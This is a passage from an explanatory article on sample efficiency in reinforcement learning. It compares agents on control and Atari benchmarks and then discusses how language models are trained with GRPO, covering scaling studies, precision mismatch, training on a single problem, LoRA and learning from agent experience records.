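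This is good evidence that BBF isn't overfitted to those 26 games, but all 55 games come from the same console, with similar screens and at most 18 actions. BBF also chooses among a fixed list of actions, so it would need changes to control a robot's joints.

Liu's team compared agents across a wider range of tasks. These are IQMs, with 1 on Gym equal to the score of a version of the model-free agent TD3, and a maximum of 1,000 on the Control Suite:

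| Agent | Gym | Control Suite, physical measurements | Control Suite, images | Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 1.50 | 898 | 701 | 0.42 |
| MR.Q | 1.36 | 886 | 686 | 0.41 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.68 | 577 | 452 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.20 | 868 | 501 | – |

DreamerV3 does best of these on Atari, with a network about 40 times as large as NASDAQ's, but it does worse than TD3 on Gym. TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the Control Suite but very badly on Gym. Before its repair, MBPO did well on Gym but often failed on the Control Suite. So a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will do well on another, even when both involve simulated robots with the same physics.

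NASDAQ and MR.Q are more consistent across the control tasks, but on Atari their IQMs are less than half of BBF's. NASDAQ uses different weights for its prediction tasks on each benchmark, so a new kind of task would require choosing new weights. MR.Q uses the same settings on every benchmark and gets nearly the same scores as NASDAQ.

Harder tasks still need more experience than these benchmarks allow. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* that even strong agents struggle to control simulated dogs and humanoids from images within 500,000 steps. Average raw scores can hide this because easy tasks, such as balancing a pole, have high scores that dominate the average.

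## Do the same problems appear when reinforcement learning trains language models?

The agents described so far mostly started with random parameters. A large language model starts reinforcement learning after *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*) in an enormous amount of text. It can already write and calculate, so reinforcement learning only has to improve a policy that works some of the time. Training can still collapse and is still sensitive to details that look unimportant, but the causes often differ from those in Atari agents. Training on a single problem can improve a model, but it may take millions of attempts.

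### Eight answers to one question

In this kind of training, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker scores each one. For mathematics, the checker can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one. Where no program can check the answer, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's ratings. A language model can also act as an agent, running commands or opening web pages and reading the results before it continues. An episode then lasts many turns and often has only one reward, at the end.

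GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from 2024, is a widely used policy-gradient method for this. It keeps PPO's clipped update but has no learned value function. Instead, it compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the six wrong answers less likely and every token of the two correct answers more likely, including any false starts the model later corrected.

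If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts gets all eight wrong 92% of the time.

GRPO has no value function, so it does not bootstrap. It therefore lacks one ingredient of the deadly triad and has no value estimates that could grow without bound. Some language models are trained with a value function, as in ordinary PPO. VAPO, a 2025 method, uses one and outperformed GRPO, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point, which are easy to arrange for a mathematics question but much harder for a laboratory experiment.

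### Which choices set the ceiling?

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how design choices affect this kind of training, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They could not train every variant for as long as they would have liked, so they fitted a curve to the early part of each run and used it to predict the rest:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

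C is the computation used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A short test can pick the wrong method if one has a higher ceiling and the other learns faster. Take two invented methods that both start at 0.30 with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 2,000:

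| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The real runs behaved like this when Khatri's team varied the batch size. Small batches looked better at first, but large ones overtook them.

| Choice | Effect in Khatri's tests |
|---|---|
| Loss function | CISPO and GSPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO |
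| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches or longer answers | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Writing new answers without waiting for each update to finish | Faster, similar ceiling |
| Way of normalising the advantages | Little difference |

When a token's probability has already changed a lot, PPO's clipping can remove the token from the update altogether, while CISPO only caps its weight.

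The team combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time. Most versions reached about the same ceiling as the full method and differed mainly in speed. The 32-bit arithmetic had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the first test. This time it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. So a choice's effect on the ceiling depends on the other choices, as the effect of PPO's network size did in Henderson's experiments.

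Three runs of ScaleRL with the same settings had ceilings within 0.015 of their average, and the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. Three runs give only a rough margin of error, but a difference of 0.09 is well outside it. With a stable method, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely matched the second half. The team's original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were so long that the program cut them off.

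The larger Llama 4 Scout model, which has 16 expert networks, exceeded the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. By contrast, larger networks often reduce the performance of agents that learn values.

### When two copies of the model disagree

Developers usually run two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that calculates the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the same token. The model therefore learns from answers generated by a slightly different policy.

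These differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose the two probabilities differ by 0.1% for each token. Over 8,000 tokens, the probability of the whole answer typically differs by about 9% if the differences are random in direction, and by a factor of about 3,000 if they are all in the same direction.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the number format. Most developers use BF16, which can store very large and very small numbers but has low precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, which also uses 16 bits. Qi's team reports that switching to FP16 almost eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable with several algorithms and models.

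Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 13,000 mathematics problems. After about 300 updates, its accuracy collapsed as the mismatch grew sharply. The greater precision of FP16 did not prevent the collapse. The researchers also tried several versions of *importance sampling*, which reweights each update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Only one version, which caps the ratio for each token separately, prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the model then failed more completely than it did with no correction.

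Lowering the learning rate from one millionth to one ten-millionth kept the mismatch small and training stable. The number format stayed the same, which is good evidence that rounding is not the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that large updates move the parameters into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. Rounding could still start the mismatch, which would explain why FP16 helped in Qi's experiments.

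A low learning rate throughout would slow early training needlessly, so Zhang, Li and colleagues keep it high at first and monitor the length of the answers. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more after roughly 100 updates, well before the collapse. By their calculation, the possible error in an update grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length multiplies the possible error by nine. They start halving the learning rate after 1.8 times as many updates as the answers took to lengthen. This stabilised both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. Both models come from the same family and were trained on the same kind of problem, so the factor of 1.8 may not suit others.

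Atari agents seem much less sensitive to such differences. DQN learns from transitions that can be 250,000 updates old. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that pre-training tunes a language model's parameters so finely that even a small bias in the updates does damage. It also describes moderately outdated data as highly damaging. In Khatri's experiments, however, training worked best when the program that writes answers could fall up to eight updates behind. Language models can therefore tolerate some outdated data, although far less than DQN.

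### One problem and two million answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching its score after training on 1,209 problems.

The model produced about two million answers to that one problem before reaching its best average result over six tests. Each round of training used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers, and the best result came after 2,000 rounds. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one example doesn't save computation and may need more.

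Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, about 40% of the model's answers to the test ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. The researchers tried rewarding any final answer that the checking program could read, whether right or wrong:

| Training on one problem | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
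| Reward for a readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |

With a different problem from the one that gave 73.6%, rewarding readable answers produced four fifths of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. The rest is harder to explain by format. The model kept improving on other problems long after it could solve the training problem nearly every time. A bonus for varied answers helped, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from a group of eight correct answers.

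The result also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% with the same problem. Qwen's developers deliberately included pre-training data that improves mathematical performance, which probably explains part of this difference. Later work suggests that the choice of problem matters too. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one problem designed to combine several sciences improved reasoning more than larger datasets did.

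### How little a reward has to teach

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines used the limit of one bit per pass-or-fail episode to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to change. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits of information.

LoRA leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter model adds about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store 320,000 bits. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, this version did as well as training the whole model.

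The match supports the argument but doesn't prove it. A few added parameters might be enough simply because the policy needs only a small change, however much information the rewards carry. Thinking Machines also limits the claim to policy-gradient methods.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the change is small. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Only forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered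 35% of the improvement.

Four per cent of an average answer is still about 250 tokens, and each one affects what the model writes next. The untrained model also could not find these choices by itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried a sampling method that favours answers that were already likely under the untrained model, but it brought no consistent improvement on AIME. So reinforcement learning changed few decisions, but it did more than make likely answers more frequent.

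### When one attempt takes hundreds of turns

Generating two million short answers to a mathematics problem is practical, but making two million attempts at a long task may not be. For *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected records of language agents repairing software and playing text adventures. The record for a single task covered several attempts and typically contained 60 to 600 turns and more than 80,000 tokens.

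If one attempt takes 80,000 tokens, a group of eight takes 640,000. When attempts are graded only pass or fail, a group in which all eight fail provides no training signal for GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At 80,000 tokens each, that many episodes would take more than 400 billion tokens. The environment can add time and expense, for example if each attempt requires a chemist to make and test a new battery material.

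The final reward doesn't show which turn went wrong, but the environment responds at every turn. For example, an error message shows what a command did, even if the attempt later fails. GRPO with only a final reward doesn't train the model to predict such responses. Two methods from 2026 make more use of these responses.

### Learning from what the environment replies

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two prediction tasks to GRPO. The agent predicts what it will see after an action, and infers which action led from one observation to the next. Both tasks use attempts the agent has already made, so they need no further interaction. This is similar to the self-prediction that helped BBF on Atari.

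The researchers tested it on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop). These are success rates, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO with prediction | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
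| 7 billion parameters | GRPO with prediction | 80.4% | 68.6% |

With three seeds, the ten-point gain on WebShop is the only one in the table that clearly exceeds the noise. The ALFWorld results for the smaller model have standard deviations of nearly 4 points, so a difference of 4.6 points could easily be due to luck. Gains with a second algorithm, GiGPO, make it more likely that the benefit is real.

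The prediction tasks add settings, including two weights and a schedule for reducing them. Keeping the weights constant lowered WebShop success from 67.0% to 62.8%, a larger drop than removing either task caused. The larger model used weights half as large as the smaller model's, so a new model may need different ones.

### Turning a record of attempts into a skill

Gou's team first has an agent attempt a task several times while it can read the record of its earlier attempts. Reading the record can help a great deal, but the benefit disappears when the record is removed. *Experience Distillation* trains the model to act as if it still had the record.

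For each step of a recorded attempt, the model reads the whole record and writes what it would now do at that step. If the attempt failed because the model edited the wrong file, it can now choose the right one. The new decisions are not carried out, so they require no further interaction with the environment. The researchers then train a copy of the model to make the same decisions without seeing the record.

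| | 749 software tasks solved | Six text adventures, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| With the record in view | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| After Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.7% (PPO) | 29.9 (GRPO) |

PPO used 9.6 times as many attempts as Experience Distillation, and GRPO used 57.2 times as many. Ordinary fine-tuning copies everything in the record, including the mistakes, which may be why it helped so little.

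The ratios probably overstate the advantage somewhat, because Gou and colleagues took each reinforcement learning run's best score but counted all its attempts, including those made after that score. The agents were also tested on the tasks they had practised, so the scores in the table measure how well the model retains what it learned about those tasks and are weak evidence of its skill on new ones. Both base models are the researchers' in-house models, which makes the comparison harder for others to repeat.

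### Does pre-training replace the trials or pay for them in advance?

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. During pre-training, the model learned to predict text written mostly by people, so it benefited from their experience without making the same attempts itself.

Pre-training mostly moves the training effort to an earlier stage, but that effort serves many tasks, because one pre-trained model can be the starting point for training in mathematics, programming and shopping. Pre-training also makes the first reward easier to find. An agent with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof by chance, whereas a pre-trained model may succeed once in ten attempts.

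If a model almost never succeeds at a task, pre-training has not prepared it well enough for reinforcement learning. One problem that Wang, Yang and colleagues tried was so hard that the model almost never solved it. Training on it raised the MATH500 score by only 9 points, less than a third of the gain from rewarding readable answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the usual remedy, *mid-training*. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers train the model on examples similar to the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough for the rewards to be useful.

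Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, which matters if the model later needs an unusual solution. In the AIME experiment, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The untrained model with the 4% of borrowed tokens solved 67.5%, although it was slightly less accurate on a single attempt.

Khatri and colleagues report that the computation used for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, two reasoning models released within about a year of each other. Pre-training has made each trial more useful, and developers have responded by running more trials.
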